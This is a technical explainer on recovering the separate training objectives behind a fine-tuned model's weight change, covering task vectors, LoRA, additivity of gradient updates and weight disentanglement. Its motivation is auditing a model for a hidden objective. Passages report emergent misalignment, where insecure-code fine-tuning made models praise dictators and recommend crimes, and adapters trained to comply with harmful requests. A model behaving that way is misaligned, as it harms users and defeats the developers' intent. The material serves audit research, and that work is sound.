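# Splitting a fine-tuned model's weight changes into the training objectives behind them

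## What a weight difference is and what it would mean to split it

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers usually build such a model in two steps. They first train it on a broad mass of text, then train it further on narrower material so that it follows instructions, say, or writes better code. The further training is fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, number by number, gives the weight difference:

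Δ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

θ is the full list of a model's weights. Adding Δ to the base weights gives exactly the fine-tuned model, so Δ contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

Fine-tuning often has more than one aim. A developer might train a model to solve maths problems and, without telling anybody, also to recommend the developer's own products. Training for both aims changes the same weights, and someone who downloads the versions from before and after fine-tuning can compute only the combined change. Splitting a weight difference means working out from that combined change what each training objective contributed. A training objective here is a reward or a loss (the error that training reduces), together with its data.

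### Task vectors and adapters

The simplest weight difference comes from fine-tuning on one task alone. It is called a task vector, written τ. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022 and showed that adding and subtracting them changes what a model can do, a practice they named task arithmetic. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, writes the addition of T task vectors as

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

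where λ is a scaling factor that the researcher tunes on validation data. The result is one model with some skill at every task, though performance falls as the number of tasks grows. Subtraction, θ_base − λτ, weakens a behaviour such as toxic language and leaves most others roughly as they were. Ilharco's group also tried analogies. Where four tasks relate as A is to B as C is to D, combining the task vectors of three of them could improve performance on the fourth without any data from it.

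The arithmetic pairs each weight with the weight in the same position, so it works only between models of identical architecture, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The researcher also already has the task vectors and adds them together. Splitting the sum back into its parts is the reverse problem, and it is much harder.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so for GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Δ has 175 billion entries too. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper kind of update. Their method freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

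W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a full update has about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 update has about 49,000 trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough at that size. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model. After training, the weight difference for that matrix is the product BA times a fixed scaling factor. Anyone who has the pair, called a LoRA adapter, can add this difference to W₀ or subtract it again.

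The factors B and A are not meaningful on their own, because replacing them with BM and M⁻¹A, for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, gives the same product. Comparisons between adapters should therefore use the product BA.

### Three measurements on a small matrix

In a simple example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has a weight difference with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), produced by two objectives, A and B. A contributed the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and B contributed the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2).

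The norm measures the size of a change. The usual norm for a matrix is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, or about 3.16. Each objective's contribution has norm √5, about 2.24, so the two contributions are the same size.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two matrices, regardless of their magnitudes. To calculate it, we write each matrix as one long vector, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both norms. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. For example, the contributions (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0, and each has a similarity of about 0.71 with their sum.

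Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to a single direction of input and produces a single direction of output. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered by strength, called the singular value. The example matrix has singular values 3 and 1. The stronger piece has 1.5 in all four entries, and the weaker one has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, which here is 10/9, or about 1.1. It is a rough count of the directions that account for the matrix's strength.

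Real task vectors are similarly concentrated. In Crisostomi's experiments with a vision model on 20 tasks, keeping only 3% of the singular components of each layer's change lowered mean accuracy by only about 1.5%. A weight difference with billions of entries may therefore have far fewer directions that matter, which is one reason to hope that it can be split.

### Four things that are easy to mistake for an objective

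A training objective includes both a dataset and the way a model is trained on it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, used one public collection of answer pairs, in which human raters had marked the better answer, to train some adapters to behave well and others to comply with harmful requests. The first group learned to imitate the preferred answers. The second group learned from the harmlessness pairs with the preferences reversed, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes one answer of a pair more likely relative to the other.

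Training stages also don't correspond one-to-one with objectives. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the data for each stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the institute AI2. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then two rounds of reinforcement learning in which a program checks its output. The first round mixes maths problems with instruction-following constraints, and the second uses only maths. Splitting the weight difference by stage would leave two objectives together in the first round and divide the maths objective between the two rounds.

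A reward or loss produces a weight update only when it is applied to examples. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, ran DPO twice from one base model with matched settings. One run favoured tasks that call for short extraction and shallow computation, and the other favoured problems that need several steps. On unfamiliar problems, the strongest directions of one update led to brittle performance, while those of the other led to better performance than the base model's. Calling both objectives "DPO" would hide the difference in the tasks they favoured.

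The model may also end up with behaviour that nobody trained for. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

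How far this carries over to other models is uncertain. In Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, the order was if anything reversed, with 1.8 to 5.2% of judged answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Either way, an investigator who observes misalignment cannot conclude that it was a training objective.

Conversely, a behavioural test can miss an objective that is easy to detect in the weights. Paul's adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences were easy to tell from normal ones by their weights, yet they complied with only slightly more harmful requests (15.3% against 11.2%). The test measured harm, but these adapters had learned to be unhelpful.

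### Three results a split could deliver

The most ambitious result is each objective's own task vector, the change the base model would have acquired from that objective alone. Someone could then try to subtract the secret product recommendations and keep the maths. But if the developer trained on both objectives at the same time (joint training), no run ever produced these separate vectors, and each update started from weights that the other objective had already changed. The separate task vectors add up to Δ only under additivity, which means that joint training gives the same update as the weighted sum of separate trainings.

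An objective's "contribution" could mean the weight change that training on it alone would produce, or the part of Δ that would be missing if the developer repeated the training without it. These are equal under additivity, but the word becomes ambiguous when additivity fails because they can then differ.

A more modest result is the recipe, meaning the proportions of a mixture. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. For a merged model, made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training, the proportions are the coefficients on the parent models. A domain's share of the data can differ from its share of the weight change. For example, a domain that supplies a tenth of the examples can cause well over a tenth of the change if the base model already handled the rest well. Neither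 kind of proportion gives a vector that can be subtracted from the weights.

The remaining possibility is a set of components that an investigator can remove one at a time, each with its own effect on behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used SVD to split each matrix of a DPO update into its 16 strongest directions (the head) and everything else (the tail). When they added each part to the base model separately, the head produced most of the visible change, while the tail left the model close to the base. But training restricted to the head did not recover the full solution, especially on unfamiliar problems. They rightly do not assume that either part corresponds to a fixed kind of behaviour, since a single DPO run produced both and the number of components is a poor guide to the number of objectives.

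Removal can be very selective. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), deleting a few components from a 12-block language model stopped it from completing "import numpy as" with "np" and barely changed its output on other text. However, that method decomposes a model's whole weights rather than a weight difference. Removing entire tasks cleanly requires something close to weight disentanglement, which Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, describe as different directions in weight space changing the model's function on separate regions of its input.

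### Why the weight difference alone does not fix a split

A model with only two weights, trained on two objectives, might have Δ = (3, 2). Perhaps one objective moved the first weight by 3 and the other moved the second by 2, so that Δ = (3, 0) + (0, 2). But (1, 2) + (2, 0) also makes (3, 2), and so does (10, −5) + (−7, 7). Any vector a can be the first part, because the second part can then be Δ − a.

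With p weights and K objectives, a full split has Kp unknowns but only p equations, one for each weight, so (K − 1)p of the unknowns can be chosen freely. A larger model does not help, because each additional weight adds K unknowns and only one equation.

Prompting the fine-tuned model cannot show which split is right, because every split adds up to the same weights and so gives the same answers. An investigator could instead add one proposed part to the base model and test the result. The base plus (3, 0) and the base plus (1, 2) are different models and may well behave differently. But to prefer one, the investigator needs some idea of what an objective does by itself, which has to come from outside Δ.

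SVD gives a single way to split a matrix whenever the singular values differ, but it requires the directions to be at right angles, and training does not. In the small matrix above, objectives A and B made rank-one contributions of equal strength. The SVD also returned two rank-one pieces, but one was three times as strong as the other and each mixed A with B. SVD could not recover the original contributions because the input directions of A and B, (2, 1) and (1, 2), overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Real tasks overlap as well. Crisostomi notes that singular vectors from different tasks need not be at right angles, so placing the tasks' separate decompositions side by side does not give the SVD of their sum.

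Other assumptions lead to other splits. If the objectives changed different weights, (3, 2) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 2). If they contributed equally, it splits into (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1). Both pairs add up to (3, 2), so whether either is correct depends on what happened in training.

If the directions are known in advance, only the amounts have to be found. If one objective can only have moved the weights along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), the amounts must be 3 and 2. In general there are K unknowns and p equations, far more equations than needed. But the directions have to be clearly distinct, because when they are nearly parallel, a small error in the weights causes a large error in the split. With (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the amounts are −17 and 20, and if the second entry of Δ were 2.1 instead of 2, they would be −18 and 21. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool for tracing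 merged models, warns that a split is "poorly identified" when two candidates' task vectors correlate above 0.95.

### What else an investigator may have

Saved checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through training, allow a split by plain subtraction. If a developer publishes the model after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, then

Δ = (θ_SFT − θ_base) + (θ_DPO − θ_SFT) + (θ_final − θ_DPO)

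holds exactly. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public chains of this kind for OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and several other models, and the developers of Olmo 3 released all their intermediate checkpoints, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The terms of the sum belong to stages, with all the mixing that a stage allows. The DPO term is also the change that DPO made to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which need not be the change it would have made to the base. For most released models, Huang and colleagues observe, the public gets only the two endpoints.

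Candidate parents are the models that somebody may have merged. They supply the directions, leaving only the coefficients to find. It is often hard to know which models to consider. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, had no documented parentage.

An investigator without candidates may still have samples of the kinds of data involved. Huang and colleagues assume access to the source the developer drew the fine-tuning data from, with each example labeled by domain. The sample doesn't have to match the developer's proportions, which the investigator is trying to find, but it must cover every domain of interest because the answer can only include domains in the sample.

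Reference models are models that the investigator trains on known objectives to learn what each one does to the weights. Paul made 38 adapters this way, and a simple classifier told the objectives apart without error, on test sets of at most about a dozen adapters. The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method. After training on DPO adapters, it rated every adapter that Paul had built by writing directions straight into the weights as healthier than every DPO adapter. Each adapter in the main comparisons also had only one objective, so the experiment shows that an objective can be recognisable when it acts alone, but not that it can be picked out of a blend.

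An investigator who has only the base model and the fine-tuned model lacks other evidence about how to split the weight difference, and so has to assume something about the parts, for instance that they lie at right angles to each other or that each affects few weights. The calculation will always produce components, so the investigator has to test separately whether any of them corresponds to an objective, by removing a component or adding it to the base model and observing what changes.

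## When separately trained updates add up

Splitting a jointly trained model's weight difference into the task vectors of two objectives, A and B, has a well-defined answer only if the two vectors add up to that difference. This additivity is exact for a single step of plain gradient descent and usually weakens as training continues.

### The first gradient step

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeating one small move. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step subtracts a small multiple of it:

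θ_new = θ − ηg

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of objectives A and B at the base weights, and let η be the learning rate. One gradient step on A alone gives the task vector τ_A = −ηg_A, and one step on B alone gives τ_B = −ηg_B. Joint training lowers the summed loss L_A + L_B. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one joint step from the base weights changes them by −η(g_A + g_B), which is exactly τ_A + τ_B.

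In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) proved this for any number of tasks. Their result also covers the scaling factor λ used in merging. Adding λ(τ_A + τ_B) to the base model is the same as taking one joint step of size λη. This holds for any architecture, whether or not the objectives agree. If g_B = −g_A, the task vectors cancel, and joint training also leaves the weights unchanged.

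### Why a gap opens at the second step

The second step on A starts from θ_base − ηg_A, where A's gradient is no longer g_A. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. With many weights it is a matrix, the Hessian, written H_A for objective A. To a first approximation the new gradient is g_A − ηH_A g_A, so two steps on A alone give

τ_A ≈ −2ηg_A + η²H_A g_A

and τ_B has the same form. In joint training, the second step starts from weights that both objectives have moved:

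τ_joint ≈ −2η(g_A + g_B) + η²(H_A + H_B)(g_A + g_B)

Subtracting this from the sum of the task vectors leaves

τ_A + τ_B − τ_joint ≈ −η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A)

The terms in η cancel, leaving each task's curvature times the other task's gradient. B's first step changes the gradient that A's second step follows, and a separate run on A doesn't include that change.

Zhou and colleagues extend the calculation to k steps. The gap then contains k(k − 1)/2 such products for each task, or one after two steps and six after four, plus smaller terms of order η³. If λ is not 1, the gap also includes products of each task's curvature and its own gradient, because the joint run's steps differ in length from those of the separate runs.

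The main theorem in their paper adds the η² term where it should subtract it, and Crisostomi, a co-author, repeats the error in a later thesis. The proof in the paper's appendix and the derivation above both end with a minus sign, and a small example confirms it.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0. Objective A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and objective B has 2(θ − 1)². Both losses are lowest at θ = 1, but B's is four times as steep. The step size is 0.1.

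| Steps | A alone | B alone | Sum | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| At convergence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At the start, the gradients are −1 and −4 and the curvatures are 1 and 4. The formula gives a two-step gap of −0.01 × (1 × (−4) + 4 × (−1)) = 0.08, which is the difference between 0.83 and 0.75. With the plus sign, the sum would be 0.67.

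In the last row, A's contribution is 1 if "contribution" means what A produces by itself, but 0 if it means what would be missing without A, because B alone also takes the weight to 1.

A smaller learning rate helps little, because the gap depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the step size to 0.05 cuts the two-step gap to a quarter, 0.02, but the joint run then covers little more than half the distance. Four steps of 0.05 leave a gap of 0.09, about the same as two steps of 0.1.

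### When the sum stays exact

Now suppose the model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, and each objective depends on only one of them. A has the loss ½(x − 1)² and B has 2(y − 1)². Two steps on A alone lead to (0.19, 0), and two on B alone lead to (0, 0.64). Joint training leads to their sum, (0.19, 0.64). At convergence the separate runs give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and joint training gives (1, 1). The sum is exact at every step because each loss has zero curvature in the only direction the other moves the weights.

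Two task vectors can be at right angles without adding up to the result of joint training, so a low cosine similarity between them doesn't establish additivity. For example, the weights (x, y) might start at (0, 0), with ½(x − 1)² + ½y² as A's loss and ½(y − 1)² as B's. Training on A alone moves the weights to (1, 0), and training on B alone moves them to (0, 1). These task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 and sum to (1, 1), but joint training converges to (1, ½) because A's loss rises as y moves away from 0. A's task vector doesn't reflect this because y already had the best value for A at the start.

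### How ordinary fine-tuning differs

The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset, so an epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step. In practice, developers train on minibatches of perhaps a hundred examples, so an epoch contains many steps and the exact result covers only the first. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) trained each task vector for 2,000 steps on 128 images at a time, which gives about two million curvature products per task by the count above. Minibatches also add noise, because separate and joint runs draw different examples.

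Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did, and these optimisers can also stop separate updates from adding up. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so its first step has a length of about η whether the gradient is large or small. In the one-weight example, the first step would move the weight to 0.1 whether the model trained on A, B or both, so the sum of the separate updates would be twice the joint update. Objectives on separate weights would still add up, because Adam rescales each weight's step individually. Crisostomi notes that momentum, adaptive step sizes and minibatch noise all break the cancellations in the proof, and that nobody has yet extended it to these optimisers.

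Zhou and colleagues think the first epoch matters most even in long training. On image-classification tasks, they measured gradient size in each of five epochs and found that it was largest in the first. They also report that the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient.

Crisostomi describes the same measurement differently, as a comparison between the first epoch's gradient and the cumulative gradient up to a later epoch. On this account, the cosine similarity was above 0.8 at the second epoch and stayed above 0.6 through the tenth. Some similarity is automatic because the cumulative gradient includes the first epoch. If the second epoch's gradient were at right angles to the first and three-quarters as long, the cosine would be 0.8. The figure for the tenth epoch is better evidence that the early direction persists, since ten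 equally long gradients at right angles to each other would give only 0.32. Still, at a cosine of 0.6, the part of the update at right angles to the first epoch's direction is larger than the part along it, so the early direction does not determine where long training ends.

Merging experiments are consistent with this. Zhou and colleagues found that merging models after one epoch of fine-tuning gave about the same accuracy as merging fully trained ones. In earlier work, they alternated between short fine-tuning and merging, and more frequent merges gave better results for the same training budget. More frequent merges should help because, by the theorem, the procedure is identical to joint training when each round is one full-batch step. But two models can be equally accurate and have quite different weights, so these experiments don't measure the gap between the sum of the separate updates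 and the joint update. Measuring that gap requires a direct comparison with jointly trained models.

### Weight disentanglement

People who merge models mostly care about what the merged model does, and for that they do not need additivity. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues identified the property they do need, and named it weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output on input x with weights θ, and let D_A and D_B be the sets of inputs that belong to tasks A and B. The model is disentangled with respect to τ_A and τ_B if, for all scaling factors λ_A and λ_B in some range,

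f(x; θ_base + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ_base + λ_Aτ_A) for x in D_A

f(x; θ_base + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ_base + λ_Bτ_B) for x in D_B

f(x; θ_base + λ_Aτ_A + λ_Bτ_B) = f(x; θ_base) for all other x

On A's inputs, in other words, adding B's vector changes nothing.

This definition takes the task vectors as given and concerns only the outputs that their sum produces. Whether the merged model is disentangled therefore doesn't depend on joint training, and a jointly trained model might have quite different weights.

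Additivity can also hold without disentanglement. For example, a model might have output θx, with A's data at x = 1 and B's at x = 2. After one gradient step, the sum of the separate updates exactly equals the joint update, as it always does. But the model has only one weight, so any change B makes to the output at x = 2 also changes the output at x = 1.

Nor does disentanglement imply good performance. A merged model that reproduces two poor specialists perfectly is still disentangled.

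The definition requires that the tasks' inputs do not overlap. This is true of a benchmark of car photographs and handwritten digits, and would be true of a model trained on maths problems and shopping questions. The definition cannot be applied when an objective, such as a preference for flattering the user, acts on every prompt, because there are then no inputs on which the other objective acts alone.

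Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error to measure departures from the ideal. For each of two tasks, they started with the base model plus that task's vector and measured how often adding the other task's vector changed the predicted label. The error is the sum of the two rates. They computed it for scaling factors from −3 to 3 in CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions. The error was low near the base model and rose when both factors exceeded 1, which helps to explain why the best factor for merging is usually below 1.

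When both factors are 0, every model in the comparison is the base model, so the error is exactly 0 and a low error nearby is not surprising. The informative result is how far the low-error region extends towards a factor of 1, where each task vector has its full size. It extended further in larger models. The researchers also found a sizeable region in the text model T5 for one pair of tasks, film-review sentiment and question answering.

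Pre-training appears to be necessary. In experiments that fine-tuned randomly initialised networks instead, the smallest network averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, hardly better than the 5.3% it scored before any training.

### Linearised fine-tuning

One explanation for why task vectors can be added was that fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so that the output responds to them almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the base weights:

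f_lin(x; θ_base + τ) = f(x; θ_base) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_base)

The last factor lists how the output on x changes as each weight increases. With ordinary task vectors inserted, this approximation's single-task accuracy was well below the real network's. CLIP had therefore not been fine-tuned in a linear regime, so linearity could not be the whole explanation.

The linear version had lower accuracy but kept a larger share of it when the vectors were added. The researchers therefore trained the linear approximation itself, a method known as linearised or tangent-space fine-tuning. The table gives the average accuracy after adding eight task vectors, with the percentage of single-task accuracy retained in brackets.

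| CLIP version | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary vectors in the linear approximation | Linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 71.4 (76.5) | 57.1 (81.9) | 76.5 (85.4) |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 (80.0) | 65.0 (85.2) | 81.3 (86.0) |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 85.1 (88.8) | 75.2 (90.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

Linearisation helps because it removes interactions. In the real network, adding τ_A and τ_B creates effects that neither vector has alone, through terms in which the two are multiplied together. In the linearised network, their effects simply add, so τ_B can disturb task A only through the term τ_B · ∇f(x; θ_base) on A's inputs. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under linearisation, disentanglement is equivalent to this term being zero for every x in D_A and the corresponding term for τ_A being zero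 for every x in D_B.

Linearity does not make the term zero. The randomly initialised networks also failed in their linearised form, with the smallest network's accuracy falling from 27.8% on single tasks to 3.8% after addition. Pre-training seems to separate the weights that matter for different kinds of input. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found evidence of this in CLIP, where the functions that the linearised model used to represent satellite images were much stronger on satellite images than on photographs of cars.

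Such a separation would also restore additivity. Under plain gradient descent, a linearised model's task vector is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇f at its training examples. If all of A's gradients are at right angles to all of B's, training on B never changes the outputs on A's data, so it never changes A's updates either. Joint training then gives exactly the sum of the two separately trained task vectors, however long it lasts. The example with separate weights is the simplest case.

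Linearised fine-tuning loses some single-task accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best result on individual tasks throughout, though its lead shrank in larger models. Dividing the merged accuracies in the table by the percentages retained puts the loss at about 4 points for the smallest model and 1 for the largest, but this estimate is rough, since it shows no loss for ViT-B/16. For a network pre-trained on ordinary labelled images, the loss outweighed the benefit, and linearised fine-tuning reached 41.8% after addition, against 54.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. A linearised model also takes two to three times as long to run.

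### Enforcing disentanglement during training

Liu and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. Their proposal, OrthoReg, keeps the real network and adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for each layer's update ΔW:

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the update's columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The researchers argue that updates of this form trained on different tasks will also tend to be at right angles to one another, and the task vectors they measured did become less similar.

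With eight task vectors added to the largest CLIP model, the penalty raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. In a test on one dataset, it increased training time by about 12%, compared with 78% for linearised fine-tuning. The penalty also made subtracting a task vector remove its task more thoroughly. With training restricted to the attention layers, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 14.7%, compared with 24.9% without the penalty.

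Liu and colleagues emphasise that the merged model retained 100.1% of single-task accuracy, up from 89.2% without the penalty. They interpret this as almost no interference. Merged accuracy did improve, but part of the rise in the percentage retained comes from weaker single-task models. Dividing merged accuracy by that percentage suggests that the single-task models averaged about 88% with the penalty and 94% without it. For the smallest model the drop is larger, from roughly 91% to 78%.

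The theory behind the method is also less secure than the results. It attributes disentanglement to task-feature specialisation, in which different tasks rely on different columns of the weight matrices. As evidence, Liu and colleagues show that the columns in a pre-trained CLIP model are nearly all at right angles to each other. But random columns with several hundred entries are also within a few degrees of a right angle, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found no disentanglement in randomly initialised networks.

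The main limitation for an investigator is that the developer has to choose linearised training or OrthoReg before training. OrthoReg also produces unusual updates. An update matrix with zero penalty has equal singular values, whereas in ordinary task vectors a few directions account for most of the strength. Success with these updates is therefore weak evidence about models fine-tuned in the normal way.

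### Models with a fixed list of classes

CLIP can classify images into any categories a user describes in words. Many other vision models are closed-vocabulary, meaning they have a fixed list of classes and need a new final layer for each task. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, tested whether disentanglement depends on CLIP's training with language. For each task, they trained a final layer on the frozen base network, then froze that layer and fine-tuned the rest. After adding the task vectors, they attached the final layer for whichever task they were testing.

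Every pre-trained network they examined had a region of low disentanglement error around its base weights. The region was largest for CLIP and smaller for two networks trained on unlabelled images. They conclude that disentanglement is a general consequence of pre-training.

The accuracies suggest that disentanglement at such small scales is of little use for splitting a weight difference in which each objective acted at full strength. The best scaling factors were between 0 and 0.15, so the merged models used at most 15% of each task vector. A network pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images averaged 72.1% with only the final layers trained and 90.0% after separate fine-tuning on each task. Adding the task vectors gave 73.8%, which keeps less than a tenth of the gain from fine-tuning. For DINO, one of the networks trained without labels, the best factor was 0, so adding task vectors did not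 help. Hazimeh and colleagues recommend training only the final layers as an alternative that takes less compute.

### From adding to splitting

Even if the updates added perfectly, an investigator could not recover them from their sum Δ alone, because many different pairs of vectors add up to the same Δ. The theorem derives the sum from the separate gradients, which the investigator does not have.

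Disentanglement links each part to its own inputs, but its definition takes the task vectors as given, and every experiment above began with vectors that the researchers had trained separately. In the linearised model, if a + b = Δ, then the effects of a and b on the output add up to the effect of Δ, whatever a and b are. This additivity is therefore not evidence for any particular split.

Knowing the inputs does narrow the choice. Someone with examples from both D_A and D_B could look for a part a that, when added to the base model, reproduces the fine-tuned model's outputs on A's examples and leaves the base model's outputs on B's examples unchanged. Many vectors may satisfy both conditions, because any change that affects neither set of examples can go into either part. They would all give the same outputs on those examples, which may be all the investigator needs.

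When an objective is hidden, the investigator has only one of the two sets, the maths problems. These may be enough to find a part of Δ that reproduces the model's new skill at maths. But without shopping questions, the investigator can't check whether that part also contains some of the training to recommend the developer's products. The rest of Δ will contain everything else that the maths problems did not reveal.

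## How far joint training departs from the sum in practice

Zhou and colleagues showed that a gap of order η² opens between joint training and the sum of separate updates after the first step. Their theorem does not give the size of the gap in a language model after thousands of steps. Measuring it requires training one model on a blend of objectives, training others on the parts of the blend, and comparing them. Few researchers have compared the models' weights; most have compared benchmark scores, which are easier to obtain but reveal less about whether a weight difference can be split.

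### Comparing the weights directly

The most direct comparison comes from *Audio-R1* (Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2026), which applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts sound as well as text. The three tasks were deciding which clips match a given recording, choosing the segment that fills a gap, and putting three shuffled segments back in order. The paper trained one model on all three tasks together and a separate model on each task, all for the same number of steps.

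The single-task updates were only weakly aligned with one another, and the joint update was more closely aligned with each of them. The lengths of the updates followed this order:

longest single-task update < joint update < sum of the three single-task updates

Jeong and colleagues correctly conclude that joint training does not simply add up independently learned updates, but their design accounts for part of the difference between the joint update and the sum. The three single-task runs together took three times as many steps as the joint run. If the joint run divided its steps equally among the tasks, additivity would predict that its update equals the average of the three single-task updates rather than their sum.

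The joint update isn't the average of the three single-task updates either, because it was longer than the longest of them, and an average can't be. An optimiser like Adam could explain some of the extra length, since its steps are about as long for a blend of tasks as for a single task. Based on length alone, the joint update could still be a scaled-down copy of the sum. If the three updates were equally long and at right angles, for instance, it could be anything from 0.58 to 1 times the sum.

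For splitting, the direction of the joint update matters more than its length. Suppose again that the three single-task updates are equally long and at right angles, and that the joint update has the same cosine similarity c with each. The best combination of the three then reproduces a fraction 3c² of the joint update's squared length, which is 75% if c is 0.5 but only 27% if c is 0.3. The remainder is at right angles to all three updates, so no choice of coefficients can recover it. Jeong and colleagues compared the updates in pairs and by length, but did not report this remainder.

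Their accuracy figures suggest why the joint run might differ from a sum.

| Training | Matching clips | Filling the gap | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80.7 | 75.0 | 27.3 |
| Matching only | 95.7 | 84.7 | 32.5 |
| Gap-filling only | 87.0 | 94.1 | 35.7 |
| Ordering only | 82.3 | 88.3 | 53.2 |
| All three | 97.6 | 96.4 | 59.7 |

Each single-task run also improved performance on the other two tasks. The separate runs probably learned some of the same things, and adding their weight changes counts those things more than once. The joint model beat every single-task model on the task that model was trained for, although only part of the joint training was on that task.

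Each task's share of the gradient also changed during joint training, even though its share of the data was fixed. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the others. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal. Nearly every clip-matching prompt soon stopped giving a signal, while many ordering prompts still gave one late in training.

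### Why low cosine similarities are weak evidence

Other studies of language models have compared separately trained updates with one another, without a joint run. *DivMerge* (2025) reports that cosine similarities between task vectors are typically close to zero, and takes this as a sign that the tasks will interfere little. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) found that the task vector for RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, was nearly orthogonal to the others. But it also found that adding two task vectors could work well even when they were correlated.

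Similarities near zero are unsurprising at this scale, since the cosine similarity of two random vectors with 8 billion entries is typically about 0.00001. The minibatch noise from two separate runs will therefore be nearly at right angles whatever the objectives are.

LoRA adapters can also differ because of their random starting values. In a rank-r adapter's update BA, A starts at random values and changes little early in training, so the update responds only to the r input directions that A initially spans. Two adapters with different starting values can therefore receive identical gradients and still have updates with a cosine similarity of only about r/k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer. For r = 16 and k = 4,096, that is about 0.004.

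This might explain an unexpected result in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026). Adapters trained for the same task in different languages were expected to have similar updates, but the similarities were low even between English and German. The paper suggests differences in grammar, tokenisation and the amount of pre-training data as possible causes. Different random starts could have the same effect. A useful control would be to train two adapters on the same data from different random starts. If their similarity is also near zero, a low similarity between two languages is not evidence of an effect of language.

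Jeong and colleagues also used LoRA, so the weak alignment between their single-task updates needs the same control. Their finding that the joint update is closer to each single-task update than those updates are to each other is harder to dismiss, because random starts alone would not bring the joint update closer.

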